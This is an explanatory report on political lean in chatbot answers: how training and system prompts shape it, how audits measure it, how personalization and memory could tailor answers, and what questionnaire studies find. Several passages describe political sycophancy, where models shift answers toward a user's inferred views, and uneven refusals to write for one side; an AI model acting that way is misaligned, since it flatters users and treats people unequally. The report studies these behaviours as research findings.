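# Political bias and political belief diversity in language model outputs, and how personalization could alter it

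## What do political lean, personalization and polarization mean for a chatbot?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions using a language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to predict which word comes next. Hundreds of millions of people get political information from chatbots. Researchers who test chatbots' answers have repeatedly found a political lean, most often to the left of the public.

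Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same text for all its readers, a chatbot composes a new answer each time and may have information about the person asking, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Political bias in chatbots therefore has two parts, the average political lean of the answers and how much the answers differ between users. Tailoring answers to each user could reduce the average bias while increasing the differences, and we don't know whether that would leave a divided public better or worse off.

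### How an answer comes about

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguishes the model from the product people use, which is the model plus the developer's instructions and filters. The model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across huge amounts of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. At this stage, the model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce a similar question about Germany.

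Developers fix that with instruction tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. As few as 1,000 pairs can be enough for the model to follow instructions it wasn't trained on.

Preference training comes next. The model generates several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine, and human raters rank them. A reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In newer variants, an AI model supplies some of the rankings. Raters have to decide, for example, whether a blunt answer about abortion is better than a hedged one, and they apply both the developer's rules and their own judgment. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also rewards answers that fit a written list of character traits. According to Anthropic's *Measuring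 political bias in Claude* (2025), one of these traits is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. How much each stage contributes to the lean is harder to establish and needs separate evidence.

After training, the developer writes a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms, and reports that this makes a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Some products add filters that block a question or change an answer. If the product has information about the user, the model usually receives that as text too, followed by the conversation so far and the question.

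A stored fact about a user typically works much as a sentence in the question does, by changing the input while the weights stay the same. When the input holds no information about the user, the model gives its default answer, which still varies a little between attempts because the model picks its words partly at random. Developers disclose only some of the steps behind an answer, so outsiders usually cannot tell which one produced a given political answer, as Timoneda points out.

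### Four ways an answer can be political

Suppose someone asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The answer is most clearly political if it takes a position, such as "yes, because nobody who works full time should be poor." *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses one flag for answers that go beyond the evidence to assert what ought to be done, and another for answers that ignore trade-offs and treat one position as the only defensible one.

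An answer can also favour a side through framing, even if it gives no verdict. "A living wage" and "a government mandate on employers" can refer to the same law. Hedging can have a similar effect, as when the law's benefits "will" arrive and the job losses "might". *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test built around international conflicts, includes starker pairs, such as "collateral damage" and "civilian casualties".

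Selection is harder to spot because every sentence may be true. An answer about the minimum wage could describe higher pay and lower staff turnover but leave out the employers who cut hours. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), which tests how models answer from politically varied news articles, notes that a fact labeled "biased" is not necessarily false, because the label refers to selective presentation. Readers can care about what an answer includes. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Americans rated chatbot answers on 20 issues, and one participant liked Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage for raising something new: "It can hurt people as well."

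Finally, the chatbot can refuse the request. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that even inaction implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. A chatbot can also refuse unevenly. If it writes an essay against a higher minimum wage but declines to write one in favour, it is taking a side, though neither reply looks partisan by itself.

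Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. Timoneda includes answers that discuss the issue without taking a position. Anthropic counts only a failure to help with the request, and wants balanced information on contested questions. One audit (a systematic test of a model or product) could therefore count a careful summary of both sides as a refusal, while another counts it as good behaviour.

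### A lean needs a reference point

Slant is the degree to which a single answer favours one political side. It can be scored by human raters or by an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge gets a left-wing and a right-wing text as anchors and places the answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced.

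A model's political lean is the direction, left or right, in which its answers differ on average from a stated reference point. The choice of reference point can change the result completely.

Suppose a chatbot consistently says that economists disagree about whether a modest minimum wage increase reduces employment, and that the gains to low-paid workers probably outweigh the harm. It spends three paragraphs on the case for an increase and one sentence on the case against.

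That is roughly balanced relative to expert opinion. The Kent A. Clark Center asked its panel of economists about a 2013 proposal for a $9 federal minimum wage. About a third agreed that it would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work, and about a third disagreed. When asked whether the policy was desirable, 47% agreed and 11% disagreed.

An answer that favours raising the minimum wage looks left-leaning compared with public opinion in at least one poll. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it mattered more to raise the minimum wage or to increase the number of entry-level jobs, and they split almost evenly, 44% to 43%.

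A chatbot that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other fails to treat them equally, whatever the public or economists think. Anthropic tests for equal treatment with paired prompts, which request the same task from opposing political perspectives, and these responses would earn a low score.

All of these reference points are less solid than they look. The Shift Project (2026), a research group at Harvard, cites a 2023 poll in which 65% of Americans supported a $15 minimum wage. Compared with that majority, a lukewarm endorsement of a modest rise hardly seems left-wing. Economists' answers also depend on the wage in question. When asked about $15, 45% expected lower employment in many states and only 14% disagreed, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy organisation. A chatbot that described economists as evenly split on $15 would be to the left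 of that panel.

Fisher and colleagues argue that there is no true political centre, since moderate views are a political position too. Stray and colleagues likewise see no reason to treat the zero point of a political questionnaire or the average of public opinion as neutral. They instead define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of equally, at the highest level where that is possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of the default answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 0.72 on the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 on the more conservative side, so the answers lean liberal by this standard. A weakness of the standard is that people may approve of an answer that is wrong.

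A model's measured lean also depends on the kind of test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire, but leading models voted more like centrists when given 48 real Swiss referenda. Saying that a model "leans left" is therefore incomplete without saying what kind of test was used.

### How an answer comes to fit the user

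*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalization as an AI system adapting its behaviour using information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. Much of this adaptation doesn't change an answer's political slant. If a café owner and a student both ask about the minimum wage, the owner might get a worked payroll example and the student a definition of elasticity, with the same slant in both. Accommodation is the narrower case in which the answer shifts toward the user's own politics. It is the political form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

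Users sometimes ask a chatbot to tailor its responses. ChatGPT's "custom instructions", for example, let people describe themselves and how they want it to respond, so someone might write "I'm a libertarian, skip the progressive talking points". *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of deliberate choice self-selected personalization, and distinguishes it from pre-selected personalization, where an algorithm does the tailoring without the user deliberately choosing it.

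Memory, a product feature that stores facts from past conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones, is closer to the pre-selected end. Akbulut and colleagues built a simple version for a five-day experiment on relationship advice. After each day's session, they generated a running summary of what the participant had said and put it in the system prompt for the next day. With such a feature, a remark about a union meeting on Monday could be part of the input on Thursday, when the same person asks about the minimum wage and has forgotten mentioning the union. Commercial products differ in what they keep and when they use it.

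A chatbot can also adapt to the wording of a question without any stored information, so switching off memory would not prevent this. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposite camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. Some of these reversals may be reasonable because, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, the rival terms do not mean exactly the same thing.

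What the user reveals also matters. Fu and colleagues compared a stated opinion with an identity label alone, such as membership of a conservative voter group. Given only a label, a model has to guess what the user thinks before it can agree. Across 13 models, those that responded strongly to opinions did not reliably respond strongly to labels.

### Two kinds of polarization

Political scientists don't agree on one definition of polarization, but two meanings matter here. The first, ideological polarization, is growing distance between groups' positions on issues. In the Napolitan poll, 56% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans put raising the minimum wage first, a gap of 23 points. If a later poll found 70% and 25%, the parties would have polarized on that question.

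Affective polarization is growing dislike between supporters of opposing parties. Bankert and Zingher (2026) describe it as a tendency to dislike, distrust and even dehumanize the other party. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other (University of Arizona), so someone who rates their own party 75 and the other 20 scores 55. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reported that affective polarization in the United States rose again in the 2024 election survey.

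According to the University of Arizona, hostility between American partisans has more to do with party as a social identity than with disagreement over issues. A chatbot could therefore push two people's views on wages further apart without making them dislike each other more, or increase their dislike without changing their views.

### Skew and separation

Polarization describes people, while skew and separation describe the answers they get. Skew is the distance between the average answer across all users and those users' average position. Separation is the difference between the answers that users with opposing politics get to the same question.

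A hypothetical chatbot has two users, Ana and Ben. On a scale from 0 (firmly for a higher minimum wage) to 10 (firmly against), Ana is at 2 and Ben is at 8, so their average is 5. The chatbot's default answer is at 3.

| What the chatbot does | Ana's answer | Ben's answer | Skew | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both the default answer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives each their own view | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
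| Moves one point toward each user | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Moves one point toward Ana only | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gives both a midpoint answer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let the default answer be *d*, and let tailoring move Ana's answer left by *a* and Ben's right by *b*. The average answer is then *d* + (*b* − *a*)/2, while the separation is *a* + *b*. Any accommodation at all adds to separation. It reduces skew only if it is lopsided in the right direction, which for a left-leaning default means moving further toward Ben than toward Ana. (With unequal numbers of Anas and Bens the average needs weighting, but the logic is the same.)

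An auditor who looks only at the average can miss all this. Timoneda describes three systems that would each score 5 on a ten-point abortion scale: one refuses to answer anyone, one gives everyone the same balanced answer, and one gives pro-choice answers to liberals and pro-life answers to conservatives.

Fisher and colleagues name the two ideals. Uniform neutrality means giving consistent answers whoever is asking, which keeps separation near zero but permits any amount of skew. Reflective neutrality means mirroring each user's own bias, which removes skew but produces the widest separation in the table. They say mirroring respects users' freedom to get what they want, but warn that it may reinforce users' existing biases. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that both sides trust than several that antagonistic groups trust separately.

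For two users and one question, the midpoint row keeps both skew and separation low. But a developer would have to find such an answer for every contested issue, and Ben might still prefer a chatbot that agrees with him. Tailoring answers to each user instead may lower skew while raising separation. Whether that leaves Ana and Ben further apart in their views depends on how closely their beliefs follow the answers they read, and on how each would have reacted to the default answer.

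## How varied are users' political beliefs, and do models reproduce that variety?

Ana and Ben each have a clear position on a single issue, but most chatbot users have more complicated views. Many Americans hold some views that fit their party and others that don't, so a chatbot that infers their views from party alone will get some of them wrong.

### The American public in nine groups

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has been sorting Americans into political types since 1987. The ninth version, *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026), sorted 10,357 adults into nine groups using their answers to 30 questions about political and cultural values, but not their party. It used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers follow similar patterns. Analysts have some freedom in choosing the number of groups, so the nine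 groups are more a convenient summary than a natural division of the country.

All figures below are percentages. The last two columns show the share who think Americans have little or no control over their financial success, and the share who are very or extremely comfortable with people using "they/them" pronouns.

| Group | Share of adults | Abortion should be illegal in all or most cases | Favour a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants | Little control over financial success | Comfortable with "they/them" |
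|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 7 | 2 | 0 | 81 | 92 |
| Loyal Liberals | 11 | 4 | 3 | 33 | 69 |
| Left-Out Left | 12 | 15 | 7 | 65 | 38 |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 18 | 27 | 15 | 29 | 14 |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 9 | 50 | 25 | 52 | 24 |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11 | 46 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Unconventional Right | 12 | 43 | 51 | 24 | 11 |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12 | 83 | 68 | 17 | 3 |
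| No Apologies Right | 9 | 73 | 81 | 11 | 4 |

A left-right line best describes the two groups at each end, which together make up only 38% of the public. The other groups fit it less well. Order and Opportunity Left, the largest group, are economically liberal and mostly Democratic, but 74% say secure borders are very or extremely important, and their views on pronouns are much closer to those of the Unconventional Right than to those of Loyal Liberals. The Left-Out Left are nearly as pessimistic about getting ahead as Leftward Progressives, but far less comfortable with "they/them" pronouns. Two groups on the right have almost the same views on abortion but are 24 points apart on deportation.

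NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a user with mixed political views. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement. When they got to immigration, he told the chatbot, "I am left on that issue." If ChatGPT had known only how Johnson usually votes, tailoring its answer to a typical Republican would have moved it further from his view on immigration.

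### People without settled opinions

Tailoring outputs to a user's political views also assumes that the user has some. Philip Converse cast doubt on this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, though the public as a whole showed no sign of shifting. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the pattern looked like a small group with firm opinions and a much larger group answering more or less at random. When Converse examined how people explained their likes and dislikes of the parties, he found that only 2.5% reasoned in ideological terms and another 9% came close.

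Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of the instability came from vague questions. After he corrected for measurement error, people's underlying attitudes looked quite stable. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder got a similar result in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) by averaging answers to many questions on the same topic, which cancels out some of the measurement error in each. John Zaller offered a different explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and their answers depend on which ones come to mind.

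The dispute matters for memory features. If Achen is right, a chatbot could build up a fair picture of someone's politics from many remarks, though one remark would be weak evidence. But if Zaller is right, users may have no single position on some issues, and a chatbot that stores one complaint about welfare as the user's view could be tailoring later answers to a passing mood. Those answers might even lead the user to settle on that view, when they were only supposed to reflect it.

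### Politics outside the United States

Americans who are culturally conservative also tend to be economically conservative, though many individuals are exceptions, but this pairing is not the norm elsewhere. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2019) used surveys from 99 countries and found that cultural conservatism more often went with left-wing economic views, such as wanting the government to protect people's incomes.

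Parties can combine left-wing economic positions with conservative cultural ones. Poland's Law and Justice party introduced a large monthly child benefit while opposing abortion, and Denmark's Social Democrats have combined a generous welfare state with strict immigration rules. For this reason, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties, scores economic and cultural positions separately. Some divides fit neither scale, such as the main one in Northern Ireland, which is over whether to stay in the United Kingdom.

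Scoring social and economic views separately can show whether a chatbot accommodates a user on one but not the other. For example, a chatbot might shift its answers to the right on both abortion and benefits for a Law and Justice voter who leans right on abortion but left on benefits. A single left-right score would count both shifts as accommodation.

### Who asks chatbots about politics?

About half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Only 8% said they were using them for election information in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

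FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that the share in that survey was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those 50 and older. Of the 427 people who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% asked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all U.S. adults.

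Comfort with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate varies more by age than by party. In *Views on AI in elections*, a poll by the survey company Verasight, 48% of adults aged 30 to 49 were comfortable doing so, compared with 22% of those 65 and older. By party, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were uncomfortable. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, an analysis of another poll, found that 15% of voters planned to ask chatbots, and that these voters were disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian. Because the people asking are not a cross-section of the public, an answer that matches average public opinion could still differ noticeably from the average view of its readers, and that average is the reference point for skew.

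Other estimates are much higher than 8%. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton research group, gives a range of 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask". The low figure is from Pew and the high one is from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Pew's question was narrow, covering only current use of chatbots and only the 2026 elections.

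In Pew's other surveys, the number rises quickly as the question gets broader. Haner (2026) covers news from chatbots, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) covers the AI-written text that now appears above many search results.

| Activity | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Ever using chatbots to get news (yes or no) | 13% |
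| Getting news from chatbots often or sometimes | 15% |
| Getting news from chatbots often, sometimes or rarely | 35% |
| Using chatbots to search for information | 42% |
| Reading AI summaries in search results | 60% |
| Coming across AI summaries at least sometimes | 77% |

The news questions give the best evidence that wording affects the results. In February, 13% said yes when Pew asked whether they ever used chatbots to get news. In August, Pew offered a scale from "often" to "never", and 35% chose something other than "never". Usage was growing, but probably not that fast. People who rarely do something seem to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but "rarely" if given the option. A looser question about elections could plausibly account for much of the gap between 8% and 40%, though differences in who took part may matter too.

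AI search summaries make all self-reported figures on AI use less reliable. Someone who searches for a candidate and reads the AI summary at the top may "just think they Googled something," as the newsletter article *Voters are using AI to fact check* puts it. The totals also don't show which chatbots people use, which will matter if Republicans and Democrats come to prefer different ones.

### Comparing a model's answers with the public's

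The best-known attempt to compare models with this variety is OpinionQA, a test that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, so they had answers from the public and 60 demographic groups to compare against. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the letters A, B, C and D. The researchers treated the letters' probabilities as the model's spread of opinion, so a probability of 0.3 for A counted like 30% of a population choosing A.

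To compare the two spreads they used the normalized Wasserstein distance. It measures how much opinion would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one spread into the other. For a question with *N* ordered options, add up the shares from the first option onward for the public (*P*) and for the model (*M*), take the gap at each step, and divide the total by *N* − 1:

distance = (|*P*₁ − *M*₁| + |*P*₂ − *M*₂| + … + |*P*ₙ − *M*ₙ|) / (*N* − 1), where *n* = *N*

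The distance ranges from 0, when the spreads are identical, to 1, when everyone in the public is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other.

Take a question with four options, from "strongly agree" (1) to "strongly disagree" (4), and two hypothetical models.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 2.5 | 0 |
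| Model A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The public's running totals are 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%, and Model A's are 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The gaps are 30, 0, 30 and 0 percentage points, which add up to 0.6, and dividing by three gives a distance of 0.2. Model A has no lean, since its average is the same as the public's, but it leaves out the strong views that 60% of the public holds. Model B keeps strong views at both ends but moves 20% of people from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It does lean, yet its distance is also 0.2. A researcher therefore has to look at the average and the spread as well as the distance to tell a lean from lost variety.

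Santurkar and colleagues found both problems. Overall, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and well-off Americans, and one of them gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. No large group of Americans, including Democrats, is that unanimous. These models are now old, but in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used the same distance measure on six newer models and again found them closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most questions.

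It isn't obvious that a chatbot should score well on this test. A model that picked its opinion at random in proportion to the polls would have a distance of 0, but it would tell one user that abortion should be legal and the next that it shouldn't. Users need something closer to a fair description of the range of views, which option probabilities don't measure. Still, the narrowing is concerning because a model that almost always produces the same view may also be poor at representing the others.

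### Why the variety goes missing

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found a similar narrowing in ordinary written responses. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, they asked 15,000 people in five countries which responses they preferred, and compared the results with the output of 21 models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' responses did.

They trace part of the problem to how developers collect preference training data. If all the candidate answers express roughly the same values, a rater with different values has no way to show it. Suppose all four candidates on immigration favour a path to legal status and differ only in tone. A rater who supports deportation can pick the politest one, but the reward model then learns about politeness and not about the rater's view on immigration. Deliberately generating candidates that express different values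 would help, but collecting more ratings of similar candidates wouldn't fix the problem.

*SimBench* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers and choices to test how well models predict the spread of responses. The best model scored about 41, where 100 is a perfect match. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided, which include most contested political questions.

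### Can a model speak for a group?

Santurkar and colleagues tried to recover the missing variety with instructions such as "answer as a conservative Republican would". This brought modest improvements, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on the profiles of survey respondents and rate political and social groups on a feeling thermometer. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, but the simulated people varied too little, and the relationships between their traits and their ratings were often wrong. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, as did running the same prompt three months later.

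In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. When the models simulated a group, their portrayals tended to resemble what outsiders say about it more than what its members say about themselves. One likely reason is that online text about a group often doesn't show whether the writer belongs to it, so models learn from both kinds of description without distinguishing them.

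Training can narrow the gap. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (2025), Suh and colleagues trained models on how different groups had answered thousands of survey questions, which cut prediction error by up to 46%. This is useful for researchers who want to predict polls, but commercial chatbots are built for a different purpose, and there is little reason to assume that their training also teaches them to do this.

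Fu and colleagues call a model's guess about someone's views from a label alone a "stereotype". Their labels came from Pew's 2021 typology, with a short profile of each group, such as "a predominantly non-Hispanic White, older Republican-aligned group". Their experiment measures how much models' answers change in response, not whether the inferred views are correct. Pew has since redrawn all nine groups, so even a picture that was accurate in 2021 would now be out of date.

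According to the new typology, if a model treated everyone on the right as a supporter of mass deportation, it would be wrong about 19% of the No Apologies Right, about half of the Unconventional Right, and 73% of the Pragmatic and Polite Right.

Stereotypes of this kind could push the chatbot's answers further apart than the users' own views. If the chatbot matched Ana (at 2) and Ben (at 8), the separation would be 6. If it instead treated them as a stereotypical progressive at 0 and a stereotypical conservative at 10, the separation would be 10. The average answer would be 5 in both cases, so the skew would stay at zero.

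## What do political questionnaires show about models, and can they be trusted?

Researchers can look for a political lean in a model by giving it a political test written for people. They often use the Political Compass, an online test from 2001 with 62 statements on topics ranging from taxes to sex. For each statement, the test-taker picks one of four responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. The result is an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

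### How answers become a position

The website doesn't publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, and the social score by 0.47.

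Agreeing with the statement "The rich are too highly taxed" counts as right-wing. If the statement has the average weight and its options are evenly spaced, "strongly agree" adds 0.555 to the economic score and "agree" adds 0.185, while the two "disagree" options subtract the same amounts. A model that gave the mild left-wing answer to all 18 economic statements would score about −3.3. A model that gave the strongest left-wing answer to 12 of them and the strongest right-wing answer to the other six would get the same score, although its politics would look very different.

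Scores near zero are ambiguous too. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, but its answers pointed left about as often as chance would predict, so it probably wasn't responding to what the statements said. About 70% of the answers from the largest model in the same family pointed in the left-libertarian direction.

### Twenty-six models, three tests

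Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar tests, SapplyValues and 8Values. Each model took each test ten times, in a new conversation each time, and could reply only with an option's code. On the Compass, 25 of the 26 landed in the left-libertarian quarter. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was left-wing on economics and very slightly authoritarian.

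The table shows average scores for six of the models. Negative numbers mean left on the economic scale and libertarian on the other two.

| Model | Compass economic | Compass social | SapplyValues authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.6 | −5.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 | −0.4 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
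| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |

The three tests agree closely on economics, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the Compass and the other two (1 would be perfect agreement). But they define "libertarian" differently. The Compass social score has almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority score (0.03), but a fairly strong one with that test's measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 models were on the pro-authority side, though usually by a small margin. "Economically left and culturally progressive" is probably a better description of these models than "left-libertarian".

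Not all models lean this way, either. In a separate experiment with seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on economics, well to the right of the others.

Sakhawat and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaire scores predict behaviour on another task. They had the same 26 models rate 1,063 news articles from far left to far right, then compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator. The models correctly identified only 2% of far-right articles, compared with 19% of far-left ones. But a model's questionnaire scores didn't significantly predict its errors.

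That null result is weak evidence, because the 26 models mostly share a lean, so their scores vary little, and because Ground News labels whole outlets rather than individual articles. Debevc and colleagues got a similar result with a much wider range of scores. They told models to adopt political personas, which moved Gemma 3 12B's economic score from −2.7 to as low as −7.4 and as high as +6.9, but had only modest effects on how models classified hate speech. Labelling text is quite different from answering a voter's question, though, so neither result shows that the scores are irrelevant to what users read.

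### Questions from American surveys

The lean looks less uniform when the questions concern current party disputes. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put questions adapted from American opinion surveys to 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. Four topics were highly polarized: the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles various issues better. The researchers asked each question ten times and coded the answers as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. Their score combines direction with consistency:

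score = (*D* − *R*) / *N* × (1 − *H* / log₂ 3)

*D* and *R* are the numbers of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican answers, and *N* is the total number of answers. *H* is entropy, which measures how scattered the answers are. It is 0 if they all fall in one category and log₂ 3 if they are split evenly among the three. A model that always gives the Democratic answer scores 1. A model that gives the Democratic answer eight times out of ten and the Republican answer twice scores 0.6 × 0.54, or about 0.33.

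Of the 41 models with usable answers, 10 scored above 0.4 ("left-leaning"), 19 between 0 and 0.4 ("center-left"), and 12 between −0.4 and 0 ("center-right"). None scored further right. The average was still left of center, but more than a quarter of the models were on the Republican side. These models are older than most in the 2026 audit, which may explain some of the difference. Missing answers may also matter, since the average response rate was 66%, and only 45% for closed models.

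Peng and colleagues also asked about five less polarized topics, including climate change and discrimination. Some center-right models gave answers that showed strong concern about discrimination, so, as with people, a model's answers on party disputes don't reliably predict its answers on other topics.

### Does forcing a choice create the lean?

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, challenged this way of testing. They found 12 earlier studies that had used the Compass on language models, ten of them with prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without such prompting, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides and 6% were refusals. They argued that if a model wouldn't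 normally take a side, the side it takes when pushed to choose is poor evidence of its politics.

They then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write opinion pieces, such as blog posts, about the same statements. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. About two-thirds of the switches that affected the economic score moved it to the right, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had exaggerated the left lean of these two models.

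Later studies that allowed free text still found a lean. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, nearly all free text, and used a trained classifier to identify the stance. They agreed that the Compass exaggerates the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, but found that instruction-tuned models still generally leaned left. When Debevc and colleagues let models write an answer before choosing an option, the economic score moved 0.65 points further left, but there were too few matched prompts to rule out chance. The format seems to affect the size of the lean more than its direction.

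This objection applies to the 2026 audit, whose Compass prompt allowed only the four standard options. Adding a neutral option wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) points out that people choose the middle of a scale both when they moderately agree and when they are undecided.

### Yes-saying, no-saying and wording

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn that models' multiple-choice answers may have the same bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal texts. In English, however, the models gave the negative answer more often when a question called for "yes" or "no" than when it offered two named options. They leaned toward "no" when asked whether they agreed with a claim, such as that a sentence is a definition. Four of the five also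 leaned toward "no" when asked whether they *disagreed* with it, even though that answer implies agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern, and the English result may not carry over to political statements.

A tendency to give the same answer to every statement couldn't explain the economic lean. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the Political Compass's economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on that axis. The social statements are split 12 to 31, which makes the social scores easier to distort. Always answering "strongly disagree" puts a model more than four points from the centre of the social axis. Faulborn and colleagues avoided this problem by writing a politically reversed version of every statement, so that agreeing with everything would produce no lean.

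Wording is a more serious problem. Röttger and colleagues moved GPT-3.5's score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) by asking it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass website's 2020 chart, although the model stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout. Sakhawat and colleagues tried ten ways of introducing the statements on seven newer models and found much smaller effects, with standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.4 points, but they didn't reword the statements themselves.

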